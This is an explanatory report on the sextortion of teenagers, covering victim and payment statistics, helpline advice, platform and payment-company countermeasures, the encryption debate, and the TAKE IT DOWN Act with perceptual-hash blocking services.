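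*Adolescent responses to coercive requests for sexual images* offers indirect evidence from 1,886 incidents in which someone had pressured or threatened a minor for a sexual picture. The victims, 91% of them women, described the incidents as young adults. They had sent a picture in 55.6% of the incidents. Those who did had significantly worse mental health and more problems at school than those who refused, according to Psychiatric News' *Teens Coerced Into Sharing Sexual Images Experience Significant Harm*.

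A teenager threatened with a fake may likewise not feel ashamed of having given in. But the teenagers who sent pictures may also have faced harsher pressure or already been in worse health, so sending the picture may not explain all of the difference. A fake could also be frightening in its own way, because the victim did nothing they could avoid next time. A good test would compare victims who faced similar threats, some with real pictures and some with fakes.

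### What happens after a victim pays

Most young victims don't pay. About half of the Australian victims (111 people) faced a demand for money, a gift card or something else of value, and 20 of them (about 18%) sent something. In Thorn's survey, 22% of victims faced a demand for money and 7% paid, which is roughly a third of those asked. Teenagers who have received a demand are much more likely to pay than the average person a blackmailer approaches, because many people never reply.

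The payments are usually small. Thirteen of the 20 Australians sent $50 or less, and only one sent more than $200. If 18% pay and the average payment is $50, a blackmailer receives about $9 for every teenager he demands money from. Spending days on each one would earn him very little for his time, which helps explain why these threats come so quickly. In Australia, 62% of young male victims received the first threat within a day of first contact, compared with 37% of young female victims.

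Demands for pictures succeed more often than demands for money. About 96 of the Australian victims faced a demand for pictures, and 34 of them (about 35%) sent more intimate material. Sending a picture costs a teenager no money, so there is no bank withdrawal for parents to notice.

Thorn and NCMEC analyzed sextortion reports that NCMEC received in selected two-week periods between 2020 and 2023. Of the victims who mentioned paying, 27% described further demands. The others may also have faced further demands without mentioning them. Only 8.9% of the sextortion reports included any information about the effects on the victim, and victims mentioned paying in 38% of those, so the 27% figure is based on about 1 in 30 reports.

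The 27% could be too low if many people filed their reports soon after paying, before the next demand arrived, or too high if victims whose blackmailers took the money and disappeared never filed a report. Thorn and NCMEC also cite a study by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which a large majority of victims, adults as well as children, said the threats continued after they paid.

A blackmailer has good reason to demand more money after a victim first pays. The payment shows him that the victim is frightened and can get money, and another demand takes only one more message. He can promise to delete the picture, but the victim can't check whether he has. Ayomide, for example, kept demanding money after the Canadian boy's first payment.

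Victims who refuse may fear that the blackmailer will publish the picture at once. Thorn's survey suggests that strangers usually don't.

| What victims know the offender did | Knew the offender offline | Knew the offender only online |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out any threat | 33% | 8% |
| Shared the picture or personal information | 24% | 6% |

Thorn and NCMEC's analysis gives a similar result. Of 1,837 reports that named a platform where the blackmailer threatened to publish, 102, or about 5.6%, confirmed that he had shared the picture. When blackmailers shared pictures, they tended to send them to the victim's friends and family rather than post them publicly.

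Both figures may be too low. A victim may not know that someone has shared a picture, and some blackmailers may have shared one after the victim filed the report. The figures also don't separate victims who paid from those who refused, so they don't show how much risk refusing adds. But a blackmailer who publishes a picture gives up his leverage, and someone threatening hundreds of strangers usually gains more by moving on to the next one.

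### What helplines advise

Helplines generally tell victims not to pay, send more pictures, or keep replying. They also suggest saving the messages and the offender's account details, blocking and reporting the account, and telling someone they trust.

Reasonably good evidence supports the advice not to pay. Payment often fails to end the demands, and blackmailers who are strangers to the victim seldom seem to carry out their threats. Sending another picture is even riskier than paying, because the blackmailer can use it too.

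Victims can find it very hard to stop replying. Thorn and NCMEC found blackmailers who set countdowns, or threatened to publish if a child left a video call or answered too slowly. These tactics keep victims from stopping to think or asking for help. The threats are often formulaic, and some appeared word for word in reports about different victims. Children who know that a blackmailer has sent the same threats to others may find it easier to stop replying.

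A few screenshots of the messages can give police an account name, a phone number or payment details to trace. In Thorn's survey, 44% of victims blocked the offender and 22% deleted the app. Deleting an app may make the messages harder to recover, so saving them first is safer.

Sixteen percent of the victims in Thorn's survey had told nobody, as had 31% of the adult victims of image-based sexual abuse. Only 23% of the victims in Thorn's survey had told a parent or another trusted family member. A parent can stay with a frightened child overnight and take over the messages, but none of the surveys cited here measures whether telling someone prevents suicide.

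For every response listed in the survey of adults, including reporting the abuse, more of the people who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful. But the survey covered all image-based sexual abuse, not only blackmail, and many respondents had the most serious abuse in mind, which may have been the hardest to fix.

Advice for dealing with a stranger also works less well when the victim knows the offender. A girl can block a former boyfriend's account and still have to sit near him in class, and he can reach her friends more easily than a stranger could. A third of the victims who knew the offender offline said he had carried out a threat. The girl may need her school or the police to intervene, as well as a way to get the pictures removed.

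Warning teenagers that one leaked nude will ruin everything may help blackmailers by making their threats more believable. In 38% of the reports with chat logs, the blackmailer exaggerated the consequences or threatened to ruin the victim's life. Thorn and NCMEC therefore want warnings to do more than tell children not to share pictures, and to stop telling them that a leak will ruin their lives. A child who believes they can get through it has less reason to pay and more reason to ask for help.

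Victims in the United States can call NCMEC at 1-800-THE-LOST, and anyone there who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988. People elsewhere can find a local reporting hotline in the directory of InHope, an international network of these hotlines.

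## Meta's account removals and the dispute over private messages

On 4 December 2026, Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it had removed more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire over three months. Meta also took down 59,000 accounts that it linked to three Nigerian sextortion networks, according to CP24's *Meta removes 1.8 million ‘sextortion’ accounts from Nigeria, Ivory Coast* (2026).

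The larger figure comes to almost 20,000 accounts a day. NCMEC received about 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, so very few of these accounts can have led to a separate report. One reason is that NCMEC's reports concern children, while many scammers target adults. DW's *Meta removes Instagram accounts running sextortion scams* reports that the accounts Meta removed in July 2024 mostly targeted adults.

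One person can also run many accounts. Meta removed roughly 63,000 Instagram accounts in 2024, and about 20 people ran some 2,500 of them, an average of about 125 each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Removed 1.8 Million Suspected Sextortion Accounts in West Africa* (2026). At that rate, around 14,400 people would have run the 1.8 million accounts. But the rate comes from a single group, and the true number could be far higher or lower.

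### What gives an account away

KBY Technologies' *Meta Removes 1.8M Sextortion Accounts* (2026) points out that Meta's announcement doesn't describe what its detection systems look for. Meta's *Combating sextortion and intimate image abuse* says only that the company has identified patterns of behaviour and built automated systems that remove the accounts. Some secrecy makes sense, because scammers would change their behaviour if they knew what the systems detect.

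Some of the likely signals appear in the warnings that apps show teenagers. When a stranger asks to connect with a teenager on Instagram, the request shows how long the stranger's account has been active, whether it is based in another country, and whether the two share any followers (Social Media Today). Snapchat warns teenagers about messages from people whom other users have blocked or reported, or who are in a region where the teenager has no other contacts, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Latest developments on tackling financial sexual extortion*.

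Many innocent people match one of these signals, and an exchange student who has just joined Instagram might match all three of the signals there. Behaviour can be stronger evidence. Ayomide followed hundreds of foreign men and boys as "Ava", and a system that counted follow requests could have detected this without reading any messages.

Meta calls the accounts "suspected", and some of its suspicions will be wrong. If it was wrong about 1 in 100, then 18,000 accounts belonged to innocent people. Honest Nigerians with friends abroad are probably most at risk of being wrongly suspected.

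### Why removals don't count victims

Removing an account protects people only if Meta does it before the scammer reaches them. Suppose a new account costs a scammer 50 cents (an invented figure) and he can write to 100 people before Meta removes it. The account adds half a cent to the cost of each attempt. If Meta removes it after he has written to five people, the account adds 10 cents per attempt.

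| | Removed after 100 people | Removed after 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Account cost per person | 0.5 cents | 10 cents |
| Break-even on account costs alone, at $30 a payment | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 300 |
| People reached by 1.8 million accounts | 180 million | 9 million |

Meta would announce the same 1.8 million removals whether it stopped every account before its first message or only after the scammers had contacted people. The count can even rise because the defence is failing, since scammers who can easily replace their accounts create more of them for Meta to remove.

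However, good detection can make replacement accounts more expensive. If Meta catches new accounts quickly, a scammer needs old ones with real-looking friends, like the hacked accounts the Ogoshi brothers bought. These cost more than creating a new account, and software can't produce them as easily.

When Meta removed the Instagram accounts in 2024, it also took down 1,300 Facebook accounts, 200 pages and 5,700 groups that offered scammers scripts, guides and collections of photos for fake profiles, according to MediaPost's *Meta Removes Thousands Of Accounts Driving Global Sextortion Scams*. Without such a group, a beginner has to find a friend to teach him. Many beginners already know one, so the removals probably did more to slow newcomers than to stop established scammers.

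KBY Technologies suggests better figures for Meta to publish, namely how many approaches reached teenagers before and after the new detection, and how quickly Meta removes reported accounts. Outsiders could then begin to work out how many people the removals had protected.

### Making each step harder

Meta and other companies have also changed their apps to interrupt the crime at several points.

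Meta prevents accounts it suspects of sextortion from seeing people's follower lists. This could make it harder for scammers to find targets and, later, to identify the people a victim would be most embarrassed to have see a picture. Ayomide included a screenshot of the Canadian boy's TikTok followers in his threat. The protection works only if Meta suspects the account in time, and a scammer can still view the list from a second account that Meta doesn't suspect.

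Meta said in a statement in IT-Online that, by default, teenagers on its apps can't receive messages from anyone they aren't already connected to. This stops a blackmailer from opening with a threat and a synthetic nude, unless he connects with the teenager first. The setting would do less against Ayomide's method, because he wrote only to people who had followed him back, and it doesn't block messages from an attractive stranger whose request a teenager has accepted.

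Instagram's nudity protection uses software on the user's phone to detect and blur probable nudes in messages. The app encourages recipients to block or report the sender, and warns people who are about to send a nude. Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center, quoted in Meta's *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024), predicted that the new feature would create "cognitive dissonance" in people open to sharing nudes and should reduce sextortion.

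Ayomide and the boy exchanged pictures on Zangi, where Meta's software doesn't run. Had they used an app with the feature, it could have interrupted them twice, when Ayomide sent the stranger's picture and when the boy sent his own. With a synthetic nude, the victim never sees the sender's warning because they never send anything. The phone might still blur the fake when it arrived and show the victim where to get help.

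Companies share signals through a programme called Lantern to try to follow offenders from one app to another. If one company bans an account for sextortion, it can pass on details such as an email address or a username, and the others can check whether the same person uses their services. Each company decides for itself what to do. A scammer can avoid a match by using new details on every app, or by moving to an app whose owner doesn't take part. Sharing also means that one company's mistake can put a user under suspicion on several apps.

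These defaults mostly protect teenagers, as long as the app knows their age. Users lose some of this protection at 18, though they may be no better at recognising Ava than they were at 17. In Australia, men aged 18 to 24 made the most complaints about sextortion in late 2025.

Some child-safety advocates called Meta's 2024 plans a PR stunt, according to MediaPost. Their suspicion is hard to test without the figures that KBY Technologies asks for. NCMEC received 23,593 reports of financial sextortion in the first half of 2025, 70% more than in the first half of 2024. KGTV's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026), an AP story, concludes that recent changes by technology companies have not stopped the surge. But the REPORT Act changed what companies report during the same period, and nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the new features.

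### What encryption hides

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and receiver read a message, so the company running the service can't. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use it, and in 2024 Meta finished making it the default on Facebook Messenger. NCMEC told the AP that the spread of encryption contributed to a 19% drop in reports that year.

Coffren (2025), the head of NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, gave the calculation behind the 19% in testimony to a US Senate committee, *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*. The raw number of reports fell 43%, from 36.2 million to 20.5 million. More than half of that fall came from a new feature that lets companies bundle reports about the same viral picture or video. After adjusting for bundling, the fall was 7 million, or 19% of the 2023 total.

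Coffren attributed it to encryption and to less reporting by a handful of platforms, but didn't say how much each contributed. US law requires companies to report child abuse material they know about but not to search for it, so a company can send fewer reports by searching less.

The 19% figure is also weak evidence about sextortion in particular, because the total covers every form of child sexual exploitation. Reports of financial sextortion rose by 24% in the same year, and reports of online enticement nearly tripled, largely because of the REPORT Act. Without encryption, these figures might have been even higher, but the fall in the total is not enough to establish that.

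Meta told the AP that it didn't introduce default encryption until it had built safety features that work with it. Several of the measures described above work with encryption. Encryption hides what people write, but Meta can usually see which accounts contact which others, and how often. A victim can also report a conversation, which sends the readable messages from the victim's phone to Meta.

The company loses the ability to spot a threat that nobody reports, which is serious in sextortion because many victims keep quiet. The Canadian boy told nobody, and Ayomide threatened him in more than 200 messages on WhatsApp, where Meta couldn't read them. Coffren told the AP that offenders quickly try to move children to apps where messages may escape detection, the Daily Sitka Sentinel reports.

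Privacy advocates reply that a company can't open messages only to the people looking for abusers. If it keeps a way to read everyone's conversations, hackers may find it, a dishonest employee may misuse it, and a government may demand to use it to find critics or journalists' sources. Someone planning to leave a violent partner also has good reason to want messages that nobody else can read.

The argument is especially strong for sextortion, because an offender who obtained intimate pictures from a company's servers could use them for blackmail. Twelve percent of the victims in Thorn's survey said the offender had hacked a device or an account. Encryption protects a private picture from someone who breaks into the company's systems, but not from malware on the user's own phone or from the person who received the picture.

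Encryption does hide some crimes, as child-safety groups argue, and privacy advocates are right that removing it would expose the messages of far more people than it would help catch. The two groups disagree mainly about how much harm each choice causes, and the 19% figure is not enough to settle that. It would be more useful to compare how often sextortion victims on Messenger came to harm before and after the change with the same rates on a similar app that stayed unencrypted.

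Meta has also announced a plan for younger children that gives parents, rather than the company, access to messages. The day before its statement on sextortion, it said it would bring its Messenger Kids app into parents' accounts, where they could see everything their children send and receive. This may suit an eight-year-old, but few 16-year-old boys would accept it, and a boy might choose another app if he knew his father would see the pictures.

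### What the Australian regulator found

Australian law requires companies including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft to report every six months on how they deal with child sexual exploitation. In July 2026 the online safety regulator, eSafety, used these reports to criticise the companies' efforts against sextortion. eSafety had received more than 2,000 sextortion complaints in the second half of 2025, or about 11 a day, according to Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026).

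People who complained named Instagram and WhatsApp most often. The apps were somewhat different for teenagers. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Instagram and WhatsApp lead in sextortion reports, iMessage is weaponized against teenagers* that offenders were targeting them through iMessage and Snapchat, and the AP adds Telegram to the apps where under-18s often received threats. These complaints don't show which app is the most dangerous. Popular apps will attract more complaints even if they are no riskier, and victims may name the app where they received the threats instead of the one where the scammer first contacted them.

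The regulator's main technical criticism concerned language analysis, software that recognises the phrases blackmailers use. *Safety regulator says Apple needs to do more to combat sextortion* (9to5Mac) explains that offenders repeat the same coercive wording across thousands of approaches, but that platforms aren't using tools that could spot it. The report found gaps on WhatsApp, iMessage, Discord and Google Messages. *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the regulator also criticised how Apple, Meta, Google and others detect child sexual abuse in general.

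Victims also had trouble reporting. Some services had no clear way to report sextortion or child abuse. Others had no category for sextortion, so a teenager being blackmailed had to choose one such as "harassment" or "nudity". Clear reporting tools matter even more on encrypted apps, where the company may never learn of a threat unless the victim reports it.

A well-designed reporting button helps only if the platform responds usefully to reports. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims of image-based sexual abuse about reporting it to platforms. The victims found the process hostile, opaque and ineffective, with forms too narrow for what had happened and inconsistent replies. Thirteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but the findings are consistent with the survey in which more adults called reporting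 unhelpful than helpful.

eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said her office had in several cases told platforms clearly how to reduce the abuse and had not seen an adequate response. Many had declined to close serious gaps in language analysis, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). Adding a "sextortion" category to a form is cheap and threatens nobody's privacy, so the companies have little excuse for leaving it out. Analysing private conversations is a harder thing to ask of them.

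### Detection on the phone

On-device detection is the usual proposal for checking private messages without breaking encryption. The receiver's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so software on the phone can check the message without sending it to anyone. Apple already detects nude pictures sent to children this way. The regulator wants Apple to look for blackmail scripts in iMessage too, and 9to5Mac thinks a similar method could work. In a test version of Apple's phone software, a developer has found signs of a feature that detects malicious messages, though this doesn't show that the feature looks for sextortion.

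The detection has to run on the victim's phone. An offender could use a modified app that skips any check on what he sends, but he can't alter the software on a stranger's phone as easily.

Some threats in the reports that Thorn and NCMEC analysed were identical from victim to victim, and a phone could recognise those copied scripts with a simple list of phrases. But scammers could then ask a chatbot to reword each threat, which would cost them almost nothing. The phone would need its own language model to recognise the meaning of a threat and not just its wording, and such a model would make more mistakes.

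As with a company's own filters, mistakes do less harm when they lead only to a private warning. If the phone wrongly flags a beach photo as a nude and blurs it, the recipient can tap once to see it. If phones instead sent suspicious pictures to a company for checking, strangers would see the innocent pictures flagged by mistake. To use invented figures, a billion private pictures a day and an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would expose 10,000 innocent pictures every day, some of them intimate.

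Many privacy advocates worry more about misuse than error. Once a phone can check messages for blackmail, its maker could change the software to look for something else, perhaps on a government's orders, and users would find the change hard to notice.

Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced the nudity warning for children together with a plan for iPhones to check photos being uploaded to Apple's online storage against a list of known abuse images. Apple would report users with enough matches. Critics warned that a government could have political pictures added to the list. Apple introduced the warning but abandoned the photo-matching plan in 2022.

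The two features ran on the same phone, but only one reported the phone's owner. A warning that stays on the phone is much easier to defend, and for sextortion it may be enough. The blackmailer needs the victim to panic, pay and tell nobody. A notice that these threats follow a common script, with a helpline number, could reach the victim within seconds. It wouldn't help the police find the blackmailer unless the victim chose to report him.

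### TikTok and the second app

TikTok began letting users exchange images in direct messages in 2025. Reports of financial sextortion on TikTok then "skyrocketed", according to Canadian data that Cybertip.ca shared with the AP.

The change would plausibly help blackmailers by removing a step. Ayomide had to persuade the boy to move from TikTok to another app before they could exchange pictures, and some people will refuse to install an app for a stranger. If he loses a third of his targets this way, removing the step would give him 50% more people to exchange pictures with, without following more accounts.

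The timing alone doesn't prove it. Financial sextortion was growing elsewhere too, and NCMEC's reports rose by more than a third between 2024 and 2025. Blackmailers who used to move their victims to Snapchat or Zangi may also have stayed on TikTok instead, so victims who would have named the second app may now name TikTok. That would increase reports about TikTok without any increase in victims.

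The numbers may also be small. Cybertip.ca receives an average of six sextortion reports a day across all platforms, or roughly 2,200 a year. If reports about TikTok had risen from 5 a month to 25 (invented figures), that fivefold increase would be only 20 more reports a month.

Comparing TikTok with other apps over the same months would help, as would comparing countries or age groups that got the feature at different times. If reports rose on TikTok and fell by the same amount elsewhere, the offenders had probably just moved to TikTok. If total reports across all apps jumped wherever the feature arrived, the case against the feature would be much stronger.

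TikTok's American company replied that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust. It also argued that bad actors find TikTok less attractive because its messages aren't end-to-end encrypted. The Canadian reports suggest that many offenders weren't put off, though the argument may hold for those who know and care about encryption. Without end-to-end encryption, TikTok can look for pictures and threats on its own servers, which WhatsApp can't do. Whether keeping the conversation on TikTok helps or harms children therefore depends partly on how well the company does this.

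### Stopping the payment

Payment companies can notice suspicious activity without reading anyone's messages. Coffren told the Senate committee that blackmailers often ask children to pay through services such as Cash App, PayPal or Apple Pay. She cited a September 2025 notice on sextortion from the US Treasury's FinCEN as one of several official calls for financial institutions to help detect and disrupt the crime.

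FinCEN's description of the trade suggests two patterns banks could look for. In the first, a teenager who has only ever paid friends suddenly sends several small sums to a stranger within a few hours, perhaps late at night. In the second, an account receives similar sums from otherwise unconnected people all over the country, and its holder keeps about a fifth and quickly sends on the rest. The second pattern is probably more reliable, because teenagers often pay strangers for game items or second-hand trainers, while few honest people would have a reason to pass money on like that.

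Closing a mule's account after the first few payments raises the blackmailer's cost per payment. Suppose a new account costs him $60 to arrange, an invented figure, and each child pays $30. If the account lasts for 100 payments, it costs him 60 cents per payment. If the company closes it after four, it costs him $15 per payment. The mule usually takes 20%, or another $6, which leaves the blackmailer $9 of the $30.

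This is why PayPal's quick deletion of the three mule accounts the AP found is more encouraging than a large number of closures would be. But PayPal may take longer to delete accounts that no reporter is watching. Blackmailers can also turn to gift cards, as Ayomide did. A shop assistant might ask a nervous 15-year-old why he needs $500 in Steam cards, but he is less likely to be questioned if he buys them online.

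Companies can also share information about payments. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, took part in the information exchange behind Meta's 1.8 million removals. In the separate October operation against West African scams, companies identified at least $11 million that authorities might be able to freeze, EconoTimes reports. That sum covered many kinds of scam, and none of it had been reported as seized or returned.

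A payment block could work whether the victim sent the picture, the offender recorded it or an AI system made it, because the money has to travel by the same routes. Nudity warnings, by contrast, can't stop someone from making a fake. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received only 75 reports from the public in which an offender had used generative AI for financial sextortion. Companies may have reported others, but the figure suggests that a defence aimed only at AI fakes would have missed most cases.

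A refused payment can still leave a child in danger. In one chat that Coffren quoted, a child said the payment would be charged to their father, and the blackmailer kept demanding it after the child talked of suicide. An app that showed only "payment declined" might make such a child feel more trapped. It would be safer for the app to explain that the request looks like blackmail and that paying often doesn't end it, and to show where the child can get help immediately.

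Payment firms can't help when the blackmailer doesn't want money. In the Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds, 60% of female victims had faced demands for intimate material. For them, help has to come from the apps that carry the messages or from people they can tell.

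## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and image matching: getting pictures removed

Blackmailers threaten to show a picture to other people unless the victim gives them money, pictures or obedience. In May 2025 the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime in the United States to show such a picture or threaten to show it, and since May 2026 the Act has required platforms to remove such pictures quickly. Several free services also try to stop a picture before it spreads. One of them, run by NCMEC, is also called Take It Down, but it is older than the law and works independently of it.

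### What the law forbids

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person online without consent. For an adult victim, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the offender meant it to, and that the picture isn't a matter of public concern. For a child, they must show that the offender wanted to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone. Agreeing to a photo, or sending it to someone, doesn't count as consent to its publication.

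The law also covers "digital forgeries", which are synthetic or altered pictures that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. The maximum prison terms are almost the same for real and forged pictures.

| Offence | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real picture or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real picture | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

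Threatening to publish an intimate image is a crime under the Act if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce or extort, or to cause mental distress. A blackmailer therefore commits a crime even if he publishes nothing and doesn't ask for money.

These terms are much shorter than the 210 months that each of the Ogoshi brothers received under older laws. The new publishing offences exclude pictures that already count as child pornography under federal law, and crimes involving those pictures carry heavier sentences. In July 2026, for example, a court sentenced a 20-year-old Iowa man to 15 years for receiving child pornography and cyberstalking after he made AI-generated sexual images of 13 minors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa (2026)). The threat offence probably adds most to existing law when the victim is an adult and the offender wants something other than money.

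The wording leaves some gaps. The Act doesn't criminalize making a synthetic nude if the maker neither publishes it nor threatens to. A clumsy fake might not count as a forgery, although it could still frighten a teenager. The Act also doesn't define "publish", so a court may have to decide whether sending a picture only to the victim's mother counts. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, considers it unclear whether the Act protects people whose faces aren't visible.

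### The first conviction

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, is believed to be the first person convicted under the Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that between December 2024 and June 2025 he sent at least six women harassing messages that included nude pictures of them, some real and some AI-generated. He also demanded that the women's mothers send him nude pictures of themselves, and threatened to circulate explicit pictures he had made of their daughters if they refused. Peter Beck, who read the court papers for the newsletter Court Watch, reports that Strahler also sent people fake nudes of themselves and threatened to show these to their friends and family unless they sent him real ones.

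Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used more than 100 web-based models. On 7 April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The Ohio broadcaster WHIO reported that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The forgery charge, brought under the Act, could cover only what he published after the law took effect on 19 May 2025. It concerned an adult, so it carried at most two years. The other charges must therefore account for most of the sentence, although the US Attorney presented it as a success for the new law.

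Police had little trouble finding Strahler. According to Beck, one of the women went to the police in Hilliard, Ohio, after receiving messages for almost two weeks. Two days later, officers questioned Strahler, who had been comforting her as a friend, and he admitted sending the messages. They arrested him on a local charge, and a protection order barred him from contacting her. Three months later, one of her colleagues began receiving the pictures.

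The man kept offending after a local arrest, until the federal charges stopped him. But he lived nearby and the victims knew him, so the case shows little about how the law will work against a stranger in Lagos or Abidjan.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men with uploading fakes to pornography sites. One, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, and some of the fakes were apparently made from school yearbook photos. Both cases remain unproven, and Beck mentions no blackmail in either. He thinks the Act is a useful tool against the most prolific offenders but doubts that it will prevent isolated abuse by a former boyfriend or a classmate.

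### Forty-eight hours

Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request has had 48 hours to remove the picture. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. Someone else can send the request for the victim. The duty applies to websites and apps that mainly carry what users post, including messages, but not to email.

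The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this part of the law. On the day this part took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. Its chairman had already written to 15 companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

The FTC also warned 12 nudifying services, without making a formal finding, that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The warnings target these services indirectly, since their main harm is making the pictures, which the Act doesn't forbid. In September the agency published advice for people whose platform had missed the 48-hour deadline (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). Its known actions under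 the Act so far are letters and guidance, with no fines.

For a sextortion victim, the larger problem is that the platform's duty begins only once the picture is posted there, so a boy who has only been threatened has nothing to report under this rule. Even after the picture is posted and reported, the platform has 48 hours to remove it, while the whole crime can be over in six. The rule can still limit how far a picture spreads and how long it stays up.

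### Blocking a picture in advance

The fingerprint services can act earlier. NCMEC's Take It Down is for pictures that show someone under 18, even if that person is now an adult, and is available in more than 30 languages (NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*). StopNCII, which began in Britain, is for pictures of adults. In both, the victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer, where software turns it into a fingerprint. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. The service adds it to a list that participating companies check uploads against.

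With Britain's Report Remove, the child submits the picture itself, and analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation decide whether it is illegal. If it is, they try to get it removed and can have it blocked before anyone has posted it. The child has to let a stranger see the picture, but this review prevents people from using the service to block ordinary holiday photos. NCMEC and StopNCII never see the picture, so they can't check what it shows. A company that finds a match should therefore look at the picture before removing it.

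An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash can also find slightly altered copies. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each that is darker. Resizing the picture hardly changes which squares are bright, so the hash stays nearly the same. To compare two pictures, software counts the positions where their hashes differ, called the Hamming distance, and reports a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold.

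In this invented example, the grid has only 12 squares.

| Picture | Hash | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011 0010 1100 | 0 |
| Smaller copy | 1011 0110 1100 | 1 |
| Cropped copy | 1001 0011 0101 | 4 |
| Unrelated photo | 0110 1011 0101 | 7 |

With a threshold of 2, the software catches the smaller copy but misses the cropped one. Raising the threshold to 4 catches both but produces more false matches. If unrelated pictures had random hashes, about 1 in 52 would match the original by chance at a threshold of 2, and about 1 in 5 at a threshold of 4.

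Real systems reduce this problem with longer hashes. PDQ, a widely used hash that Meta released, has 256 bits, and companies commonly treat a difference of up to 31 bits as a match. Two random hashes would differ in about 128 bits, so they would almost never match by accident. But pictures aren't random, and two different selfies in front of the same mirror can have more similar hashes, which is another reason for a person to check matches.

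The Act doesn't explain what makes a copy "identical", so a platform that used only exact-match fingerprints could argue that it had complied, even if someone had reposted the picture with a thin border. The FTC encourages but doesn't require platforms to use hashing to keep removed pictures from coming back, and to share their hashes with NCMEC and StopNCII.

### What the list can't block

A victim needs a copy of the picture to make a fingerprint. Someone who sent a nude may still have it, or the blackmailer may have included it with the threat. But the families filmed by hacked cameras in South Korea had no copies, and most didn't know they had been filmed. People who receive bluff emails have nothing to fingerprint, because the video doesn't exist.

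Synthetic nudes make this problem harder. A fake made from a different photo has an unrelated hash, and one made from the same photo with a different body or pose may also fall outside the threshold. A blackmailer can make ten versions in the time it takes a victim to find and fingerprint one. He can also send the victim one version and keep another to publish. Blocking the first still stops him from using that file, but the victim can't be sure that no other fake will appear.

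A financial blackmailer seldom publishes the pictures, so he has little reason to go to that trouble. A vindictive former partner may keep making new ones, as Strahler did. Matching works best against someone who has one real picture and against strangers who repost a file they found.

Companies outside the scheme ignore the list, and the operators of pornography sites that specialise in abuse don't want to join. Victims can't reason with these operators, but authorities can sometimes seize their sites. In June 2026, US agencies announced that they had used the Act to seize two sites carrying fakes of famous women, after a tip from Italy. The same month, French police arrested a man in Nice who had allegedly helped run them.

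In September New York prosecutors seized 12 celebrity deepfake sites that contained the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). In October the FBI and French authorities seized two more sites, where some of the videos appeared to have been recorded or stolen from girls on social media (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*). A seizure removes everything on a site at once, including pictures the victims never knew about. But copies survive elsewhere, and an operator who remains free can open another site.

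The list's most serious limit for sextortion is private sending, which is how blackmailers usually carry out their threats, if they do at all. The list doesn't help when the blackmailer uses email, text messages or an end-to-end encrypted app, though it may help if he uses unencrypted messages on a participating platform that checks them. A victim can therefore be fairly confident that a known picture won't stay on Instagram for long, but can't be confident that the blackmailer won't send it to their family.

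That confidence may still make a victim less likely to pay, because a blackmailer who threatens to post a picture "everywhere" is exaggerating if several of the largest platforms will recognise it. Making a fingerprint also gives a frightened teenager something useful to do in the middle of the night. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who use these services pay less often.

The services are free, but some companies charge sextortion victims for help. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" business, alleging that it misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the business's activities. The case is unrelated to the 48-hour rule, and the allegations remain unproven, but nobody can guarantee those results, and victims shouldn't have to pay for such a promise.

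### Too much removal, or too little?

The Act had bipartisan support, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent. Senator Cory Booker had briefly held it up over vague wording and criminal penalties that he thought might be too broad. Critics outside Congress worried more about the removal rule. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, agrees that intimate image abuse is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

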